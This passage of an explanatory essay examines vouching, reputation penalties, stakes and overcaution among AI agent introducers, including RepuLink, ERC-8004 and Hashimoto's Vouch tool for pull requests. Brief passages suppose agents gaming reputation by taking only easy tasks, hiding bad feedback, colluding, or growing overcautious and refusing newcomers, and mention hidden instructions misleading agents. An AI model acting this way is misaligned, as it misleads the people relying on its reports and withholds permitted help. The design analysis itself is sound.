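| Ana's agent | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Carlos's agent | 0.16 | 0.02 |

These settings are only for illustration. In RepuLink, all the reputations in a network add up to 1, so a working system would need a much smaller γ to keep a single penalty from wiping out an introducer's reputation. A smaller γ would also give Carlos's agent a smaller share of the blame.

An introducer that endorses many parties loses less for each failure, but each of its endorsements also counts for less. This is reasonable if Ben wants to know how often Ana's agent is wrong, but less so as a response to harm, because an introducer with 20 failures among 100 endorsed parties gets the same penalty as one with 2 among 10.

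RepuLink also rewards endorsers for positive feedback by a matching formula, with its own sensitivity, λ. For a direct endorser, the reward minus the penalty comes to

γ × the endorsement weight × (e^(−βN) − e^(−λP))

where P is the total positive feedback. If β and λ are equal, the endorser loses overall only if the subject's negative feedback exceeds its positive feedback. Suppose the bookkeeper has earned 100 points for small jobs before she cheats Ben and gets −10. With the same settings as before, the adjustment for Ana's agent falls from a bonus of 0.50 to a bonus of 0.18, but it never becomes a penalty. A patient attacker like Jia Tan could therefore betray a project without costing an endorser more than part of its bonus. Making β much larger than λ would help, but introducers would then lose more when an honest subject made a mistake.

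In a simulation with seven parties, two endorsers received positive ratings equally often for their own work, but the one that endorsed a well-behaved party finished with a reputation of about 0.87 and the one that endorsed a badly behaved party with about 0.60. On data from two bitcoin marketplaces, RepuLink separated users with high and low reputations better than five other methods did. But the marketplaces had no endorsements, so Wu and Konstantinidis took these from a consumer review site. They also defined a high reputation partly by the number of endorsements a user had. Because they used old records, nobody in the data could respond to a penalty. The tests therefore show how RepuLink ranks people, but not whether it makes introducers more careful.

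### Stakes in agent protocols

A stake is money that an agent or its principal deposits and loses if the agent breaks the rules. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare the use of stakes in three protocols for AI agents. The task-sharing protocol A2A has no stakes. The payment protocol AP2 doesn't standardise them, although companies could add insurance or performance bonds. ERC-8004 supports checks in which other parties put up a stake and rerun a task to see whether the agent did it correctly. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, these checks are meant for high-stakes tasks, and ordinary client ratings for the rest.

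The ERC-8004 stake backs a check of finished work, not an introduction. That kind of check works for a calculation that another computer can repeat, but nobody can rerun a year of bookkeeping to find out whether Ana's agent was right to recommend her. The survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) finds that most work on staking, insurance and related methods still consists of proposals, local protocols and isolated prototypes.

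Hu and Rong recommend small deposits for low-impact tasks and larger ones as the possible harm grows. They warn that deposits work poorly against attackers who are willing to lose the money, and that a penalty can't undo a catastrophe. A deposit also wouldn't stop a hidden instruction from misleading an honest agent, because the agent wouldn't know it was putting the money at risk.

### Would introducers stop helping newcomers?

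If Ana gets $50 for an introduction and must pay $2,000 if it fails, she should refuse unless she is at least 97.5% sure it will succeed. If 90% of new bookkeepers are good but nobody can yet tell which, Ana would turn them all away. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar problem with agents that inflate their reputations by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. An introducer could do the same by recommending only people everyone already trusts.

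Smaller guarantees would help. If a newcomer's first job puts only $200 at risk, the same $50 covers a failure rate of up to 25%. RepuLink instead gives newcomers a starting reputation based on who introduces them, then rewards the introducers if the newcomers do well. It also rewards introducers for endorsing people who were already well known, so they have no special reason to look for unknown talent.

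Another option is to ask Ana's agent for a probability and score its accuracy. The Brier score, a common method, sets the penalty as the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). If a newcomer has an 80% chance of success, an agent that says 80% has an average penalty of 0.16, while one that overstates its confidence and says 99% averages about 0.20. The agent would still score better by sticking to easy cases, so the system should compare its score with the score it would get by always stating the average success rate for similar newcomers.

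Rewarding introducers may not lead them to refer people they habitually overlook. *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* studied a recruitment drive for a firm in Malawi and found that men referred few women, even though they could find qualified women when researchers specifically asked for them. Paying men for their recruits' performance did not change this. An AI introducer that searches only its principal's contacts could leave out the same people, so Ben's agent may also need to advertise openly.

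### Hidden failures, collusion and new names

Introducers with a reputation to protect have a reason to hide bad outcomes. If Ana's agent collects the feedback, it can ask only satisfied clients. Recipients should report results without going through the introducer. If Ana guarantees the introduction, Ben has a reason to report a failure, because he can't claim the money otherwise. Ana might still offer to pay him privately if he keeps quiet, so it is safer for an independent party to hold her deposit and record every claim.

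Ana and the bookkeeper could also collude. If the bookkeeper can steal $20,000 from Ben's payroll, they can forfeit the $2,000 guarantee and share the other $18,000. Hu and Rong describe a related danger, in which an agent behaves well in small transactions and cheats in a large one. Ben can limit the temptation by giving the bookkeeper access to little more money than the guarantee covers.

Recipients can cheat too. Ben might claim that good work was bad to collect $2,000, perhaps with help from whoever judges the claim. Hu and Rong recommend basing penalties on objective conditions that the parties agree on beforehand. It is easy to establish that the tax office received a return after the deadline, but harder to settle whether the bookkeeper did poor work. But a guarantee limited to such conditions won't cover many of the failures that matter to Ben.

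An introducer with a bad record can also start again under a new name, so the threat of losing its reputation deters it by no more than the cost of building an equally good one. If a new identity with the same standing costs $20, a reputation penalty worth $300 deters it no more than a $20 penalty would. RepuLink keeps the records of parties that leave so that it can reconnect them if they return, but it still needs a way to recognise them. TrustDavis has a stronger defence, because a new name has no guarantors. Honest newcomers have no guarantors either, so this rule also makes it hard for them to get started.

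### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

An agent normally has no money of its own, so Ana has to pay for any guarantee her agent gives. She should decide in advance how much the agent may promise, for example $2,000 for one person and $5,000 in total. Ben's agent should check that Ana has authorised the guarantee and that the money exists, since a promise from an agent that can't pay is no better than an adviser's vouch.

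Making the principal pay puts the cost on someone who can improve the agent, but it affects some principals more than others. A large company might treat $2,000 as a routine expense, while Ana might forbid her agent to make introductions. Hu and Rong warn that high stakes favour rich participants and could concentrate the market. So Ben's agent should still listen to introducers who can't afford a guarantee. They can offer evidence that Ben can check, and he can start with a smaller job.

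### Withdrawing a vouch

Suppose Ana's agent learns in March that the bookkeeper has been stealing from a client. Ben may still be relying on the reference from December, so the agent needs to withdraw it. The agent should send a signed notice to everyone it gave the reference to, so it needs to have kept a list. Anyone who passed the reference on should pass on the withdrawal too. If the agent published the reference, it should publish the withdrawal in the same place, and recipients should check there before making a new decision. The agent should also tell anyone who guaranteed the bookkeeper to Ana and anyone it persuaded to endorse the bookkeeper.

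In the notice, the agent should identify the original reference, list the claims that no longer hold and explain why, as far as it is allowed to. The reason matters because the recipient should respond differently to "I have learned that she took money from a client" than to "Ana no longer uses her, so I can't report on her recent work". The agent should normally send the bookkeeper a copy so that she can correct any mistakes. But if a warning might help her empty Ben's account, the agent should notify Ben's agent first. Ben's agent can then suspend her access while it checks whether the accusation is true.

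If Ana withdraws her vouch, she should still be responsible for losses Ben has already suffered by relying on it. Hambros could not have escaped its obligation by changing its mind after the Dutch bank had paid the shipyard. RepuLink, however, calculates penalties from current endorsements, so an introducer that hears bad news early could avoid a penalty by dropping its endorsement before the negative feedback arrives. Wu and Konstantinidis kept endorsements fixed in their seven-party simulation because endorsers would otherwise have gradually withdrawn them and the effect would have faded. To stop introducers from avoiding penalties this way, the system could base each penalty on the endorsements that were in force when the recipient relied on them.

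If the penalty were the same whether or not it withdrew, though, Ana's agent might say nothing and hope that nobody found out. It should lose less reputation if it reports the problem promptly, and Ana's guarantee should not cover new work that Ben gives the bookkeeper after the warning. Ben would need time to find a replacement, so the guarantee might continue for a week or two on work the bookkeeper had already begun.

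Some vouches should expire even if no one has found a problem. Hu and Rong recommend short lifetimes for credentials and a fresh assessment when an agent gets a new model or a new owner. If the bookkeeper's software agent has handled invoices well for a year and its developer then replaces the model, a reference based on that year describes the old model. The bookkeeper's agent should tell Ana's agent about the change, and Ana's agent should tell Ben's that it can't yet vouch for the new version.

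## When is caution worth the introductions it prevents?

Ana's agent could avoid every penalty for a bad introduction by never introducing anyone. Ben would have nothing to complain about, but he also wouldn't meet a bookkeeper who might have saved him money, and neither of them would know what they had missed. The harm from a bad introduction is usually easier to see than the harm from a missing one, so an introducer that learns only from complaints will probably become too cautious.

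### What acquaintances are worth

In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that acquaintances, or weak ties, are often more useful than close friends to people looking for work. Close friends tend to know the same people and hear the same news. MIT News explains that acquaintances have social networks that overlap less with yours, so they can pass on information that wouldn't otherwise reach you. Wang and Uzzi (2022) describe the most useful contacts as friends of a friend, the people a job seeker would least expect to be able or willing to help.

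Later studies of social networks seemed to show the opposite, because people more often ended up working at the same company as a close contact. But close friends in the same trade might join the same company anyway, so this doesn't show that the friendship led to the job.

Karthik Rajkumar, a social scientist at LinkedIn, and four co-authors published an experimental test in 2022. LinkedIn had randomly given members different versions of "People You May Know", its feature for suggesting new contacts, and some versions produced more weak ties than others. An experiment in 2015 covered more than 4 million members, who formed over 19 million new connections. Another round in 2019 covered more than 16 million members and created about 2 billion connections.

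The researchers counted a job as passing through a connection if a member joined a contact's company at least a year after the contact started there and at least a year after the two connected. In the 2015 experiment, the chance of this rose with the number of contacts the two shared, up to about ten, and then fell. When the researchers measured tie strength by how often the two exchanged messages, the weakest ties helped most. The chance for any single connection was well under 1%, so the benefit came from having many of them. In 2019, weak ties also led members to apply for more jobs, especially in industries that relied heavily on software.

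These results don't show that the contacts recommended anyone. A member might have learned of a vacancy from a contact's post, or noticed where the contact worked. LinkedIn's suggestions were also much like bare introductions, since it proposed matches without vouching for either side. The experiments are therefore good evidence that putting near-strangers in touch can be valuable even without a vouch. They measured job moves, not the quality of the new employees' work, so they are weaker evidence of how employers benefited.

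### Who loses when introducers are cautious?

If people find good jobs through their connections, people with few connections are at a disadvantage. A bookkeeper who has just moved to Ben's town may be as good as her rivals but have nobody to recommend her. Introducers can make this worse by favouring relatives or people like themselves, as men did in the Kolkata and Malawi studies.

Even a fair introducer turns away reliable people when it is cautious. In the earlier example, Ana's agent turned away 20 of the 100 reliable bookkeepers who asked it for a vouch. The strictest introducer in the same comparison turned away 80. That introducer would have an excellent record, because only one in 21 of the people it vouched for would turn out badly, and the record would not include the 80 reliable bookkeepers it refused.

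This isn't a reason to vouch for strangers without evidence, since a vouch that everyone gets wouldn't help the newcomer either. She would gain more from a chance to show what she can do.

### How sure does Ben need to be?

Coleman's rule for when trust is a good bet also gives a minimum for p, the chance that the bookkeeper is reliable. With B for Ben's gain if she is and L for his loss if she isn't, relying on her is worthwhile on average if

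p > L / (B + L)

Suppose a reliable bookkeeper would save Ben $200, while an unreliable one with full access to his accounts would cost him $5,000. To break even on average, he needs the chance that a bookkeeper is reliable to be at least 5,000 / 5,200, or about 96%. A vouch from Ana's agent raises that chance from 50% to only 80%. If Ben hired the bookkeeper anyway, he would lose $840 on average.

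The table applies the rule to smaller steps, on the assumption that a reliable bookkeeper is worth the same $200 to Ben each time.

| What Ben or his agent does | Loss if she is unreliable | Chance of reliability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reads her message | $1 | 0.5% |
| Talks to her for half an hour | $20 | 9% |
| Gives her a small trial job | $300 | 60% |
| Gives her full access to his accounts | $5,000 | 96% |

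So the same 80% is more than enough for a trial job but far too little for full access. Ben's agent only has to decide whether the bookkeeper has shown enough for the next step, not whether she is trustworthy in general.

### Limiting the loss can do more than a better vouch

To reach 96%, Ben's agent needs odds of 25 to 1. Starting from even odds, it needs a vouch with a likelihood ratio of 25, but a vouch from Ana's agent has a ratio of only 4. Ana's agent could reach 25 by cutting the share of unreliable bookkeepers it vouches for from 20% to about 3% without turning away more good ones. Even the strictest introducer in the earlier comparison, with a ratio of 20, would fall slightly short.

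Ben could instead limit the loss to $300, for example by asking the bookkeeper to sort one month of receipts from copies that contain nothing sensitive, and paying her only after he has checked the work. He would then need odds of only 1.5 to 1. With the same vouch, he would gain $100 on average instead of losing $840.

The limit works only if $300 is the most he can lose. A trial may also be worth less than a full job. If one month of sorted receipts saves Ben only $50, the threshold rises to 86%, and at 80% he would lose $20 on average. He might still accept that loss to learn how well she works.

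He can learn a lot about her competence from a trial. Suppose a reliable bookkeeper passes a trial 95% of the time and a careless one 25% of the time. If she passes one trial, the chance that she is reliable rises from 80% to 94%. A second, independent pass raises it to 98%, which is enough for full access.

But if the unreliable bookkeepers are patient thieves who pass every trial, two passes leave the chance that this bookkeeper is reliable at about 78%, slightly lower than at the start. Jia Tan passed a trial of this kind with his early work on XZ. Ben should therefore keep some limits after the trial, for example by letting the bookkeeper prepare payments that Ben has to approve.

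### When someone else bears the loss

Suppose Ben wants the bookkeeper to run his company's payroll, and a serious mistake would cost him $300 and his employees $4,700 in late wages and bank charges. If he counts only his own loss, he needs a 60% chance that she'll avoid one, and the vouch is enough for him to hire her. Counting his employees' losses too raises the threshold to 96%, and he won't hire her. The employees would bear most of the risk without having heard the vouch, just as Randi W. had never seen the letters that recommended her vice-principal.

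Introducers can overlook other people's gains as well. Ana's agent loses almost nothing when it turns away a good bookkeeper, but the bookkeeper may lose a valuable client. If the trial job were worth $300 to the bookkeeper and $200 to Ben, the total gain would be $500, and the threshold would fall from 60% for Ben alone to 37.5% for the two of them together. Ben doesn't have to accept a bad bet for her benefit, but she could take on some of his risk, for example by offering to redo faulty work for free.

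### Five possible answers to a request

Ana's agent has to answer the bookkeeper before Ben's agent can weigh any of this. The table compares its options.

| Answer | Facts that favour it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The agent knows of serious misconduct, or Ben has said he wants no such messages | If the agent is wrong about her, an honest bookkeeper loses her chance |
| Forward neutrally | The agent knows nothing for or against her, and Ben accepts messages from strangers | Ben's agent has to read the message and may mistake it for an endorsement |
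| Introduce with stated limits | Ben's need matches her offer and both have agreed, but there is little evidence of quality | Ben may treat a good match as evidence of good work |
| Vouch for one purpose | The agent has recent, first-hand evidence of similar work | Ben still needs other evidence for other kinds of work |
| Vouch fully | The agent has strong evidence of her identity, her authority and every kind of work Ben might give her | One mistake can affect everything he entrusts to her |

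Ana's agent can answer each part of a request differently. In the better of the two introductions, it vouched for the bookkeeper's punctuality but not for her payroll work. A full vouch would rarely be justified, because few introducers have seen someone do every kind of work a recipient might want.

The right level of caution should also depend on how much Ben could lose. If he plans only a short call, a neutral forward may be all he needs. If he is about to hand over his payroll, a vague introduction could do more harm than a refusal, particularly if he tends to treat anything from Ana's side as a recommendation.

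Reading a neutrally forwarded message costs only $1 in the table of thresholds, but the recipient pays that for every message. If only one sender in a thousand is any good, reading them all wastes money. Software projects that accept work from strangers have recently faced this problem.

### Hashimoto's Vouch

Outsiders can propose changes to open-source projects on sites such as GitHub by opening pull requests, which the projects' maintainers accept or reject. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released *Vouch*, a tool that lets projects turn away pull requests from people nobody has vouched for. He argues in its documentation that writing a change used to take enough effort to deter most unqualified people, but AI tools now let anyone produce a plausible one with little understanding.

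Other maintainers have the same complaint. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied the AI rules of 67 prominent projects and found that maintainers consistently described reviewing, not writing, as the bottleneck. In one case, a 19,000-line pull request generated with Claude Code led more than 80 developers to petition for a ban on AI-assisted contributions to Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript.

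Suppose a good pull request saves a project's maintainers three hours and a bad one wastes one hour. Under the threshold rule, reading pull requests from unknown people is worthwhile if at least 25% of them are good. If AI tools flood the project with bad ones and the share of good ones falls from 60% to 20%, reading them all loses the maintainers time overall.

Ghostty, a terminal program that Hashimoto maintains in his free time, uses Vouch to control who may contribute. A newcomer writes a short request, in their own words and not an AI's, describing the change they want to make and why. If a maintainer approves, the newcomer can open pull requests from then on. Software closes pull requests from anyone else, including people who contributed before the system began and have not yet asked for a vouch.

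A maintainer can also denounce someone who repeatedly breaks the rules or submits poor work. The project adds that person's name to a public list, and bots close everything the person sends afterwards.

In this system, a maintainer may vouch for a newcomer after reading only a few sentences about them. The vouch is closer to permission to submit work than to a claim that the work is good. This is reasonable because maintainers still review each change, so a mistaken vouch should waste some of their time but not make the program unsafe. Vouch wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan, who could easily have described a useful improvement.

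### Does the gate pay for itself?

Suppose 100 newcomers each want to submit one pull request, and every vouch request takes five minutes to read. The gate admits 75% of those whose work is good and 12.5% of the rest. The table shows the net hours the maintainers gain or lose, using the same time figures as before.

| Newcomers with good work | Without the gate | With the gate | Good newcomers turned away |
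|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 20 hours lost | 27 hours gained | 5 |
| 60 of 100 | 140 hours gained | 122 hours gained | 15 |

A gate helps when most submissions are bad and does harm when most are good. Nobody appears to have measured what share of Ghostty's submissions are bad, and Yang and colleagues did not test whether any project's rules worked. The gate could also become less accurate, because an AI tool that can write a plausible change can write a plausible request to make one, regardless of the rules.

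Vouch received 3,024 stars, which are similar to bookmarks, within two weeks of its creation on 5 February, according to ecosyste.ms (2026), a service that tracks open-source software. Stars show interest but not how many projects enforce the rules. Hashimoto calls the system experimental. Its ready-made tools are for GitHub, but he said in April that his own project would leave GitHub (Hashimoto, 2026, *Ghostty Is Leaving GitHub*). The list is a text file that projects can use on any site.

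*Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) examined the AI policies of 209 projects and found that Ghostty still required vouches in September. It also describes several projects with stricter policies. Ladybird, which is building a web browser, no longer accepts pull requests from the public, and OpenAI accepts them for its coding tool Codex only by invitation. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) describes Ghostty's approach as a conditional policy, not a blanket ban, which is better for outsiders because their requests might succeed.

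### Sharing lists between projects

Each project using Vouch decides who may vouch and what a vouch allows. Hashimoto wrote in his announcement that he is "not the value police for the world." But a project can import other projects' lists, so that someone vouched for in one project automatically gains access to another. This would spare good contributors from proving themselves repeatedly.

It also brings back the problems of transitive trust. In *Vouch*, a discussion chwtutha started on the programmers' forum Hacker News, alexjurkiewicz approved of lists within a single organisation but pointed out that PGP's web of trust had already failed. The commenter warned that a shared network is only as strict as its laxest member, that few people want to vet newcomers, and that people rarely update their trust decisions.

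The warning about lax members seems right for any project that imports a list without checking it. If a project accepts ten lists and one of them admits everybody, a careless contributor can get in through that one, much as the bookkeeper needed only one of five introducers to say yes. The comparison with PGP is less exact within a single project, because maintainers who need contributors and review their work have a reason to vet newcomers and can remove a bad name with one change to a file.

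An entry in the lists requires only a username, with other details optional, so another project may not be able to tell what work the vouch covers. Someone trusted to fix a spelling mistake in one project could then be allowed to submit security code in another. *private open source* (2026), a blog post that considers vouching for online communities, compares it to children admitting a newcomer because "they're my neighbor, they're cool". That may be enough to join a game, but it doesn't show what the newcomer can do.

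A public score would remove even more of the context. In *Show HN*, the developer rosslazer describes a program that collects Vouch lists from across GitHub and gives each person a reputation score, with more weight for popular projects. The next step would be to let projects use these scores to approve newcomers automatically. If one project had copied a vouch from another, the program would count the copy as a second opinion.

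A mistaken denouncement can do more damage than a mistaken vouch when it spreads. The vouch gives another project a bad pull request to review, but the denouncement could shut a person out of many projects whose maintainers have never seen their work. Projects could treat an imported denouncement as a reason to look more closely, and block someone only because of their own experience with that person.

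### Newcomers and future maintainers

Robles and German worry that if existing members decide who may contribute, they may keep choosing people like themselves, since people tend to form relationships with others who are similar. Future maintainers come from among the contributors, so the effect could build up over time. This argument is based on research on social networks, not on data from Ghostty, whose maintainers can approve a complete stranger.

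Robles and German also point out that reviewing a newcomer's work used to train the newcomer. Someone who sent a small fix, got comments and tried again might eventually help run the project. Maintainers who can now produce the same fix faster with an AI agent have less reason to spend time on a beginner, even if the project will need a new maintainer in ten years. That future benefit belongs in B in the threshold rule, but a busy maintainer could easily leave it out. Robles and German don't recommend reopening projects to everyone, because the burden of reviewing would return.

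A project can accept newcomers without a vouch and still limit how much of its maintainers' time each one can waste. Yang and colleagues report that Jaeger, a tool for monitoring software, limits how many pull requests a new contributor can have open at once. This does little against one person with 100 new accounts, since each account could open its own pull requests. According to Robles and German, GitHub has since introduced a similar limit for people without permission to change a project's code, and projects can exempt contributors they trust.
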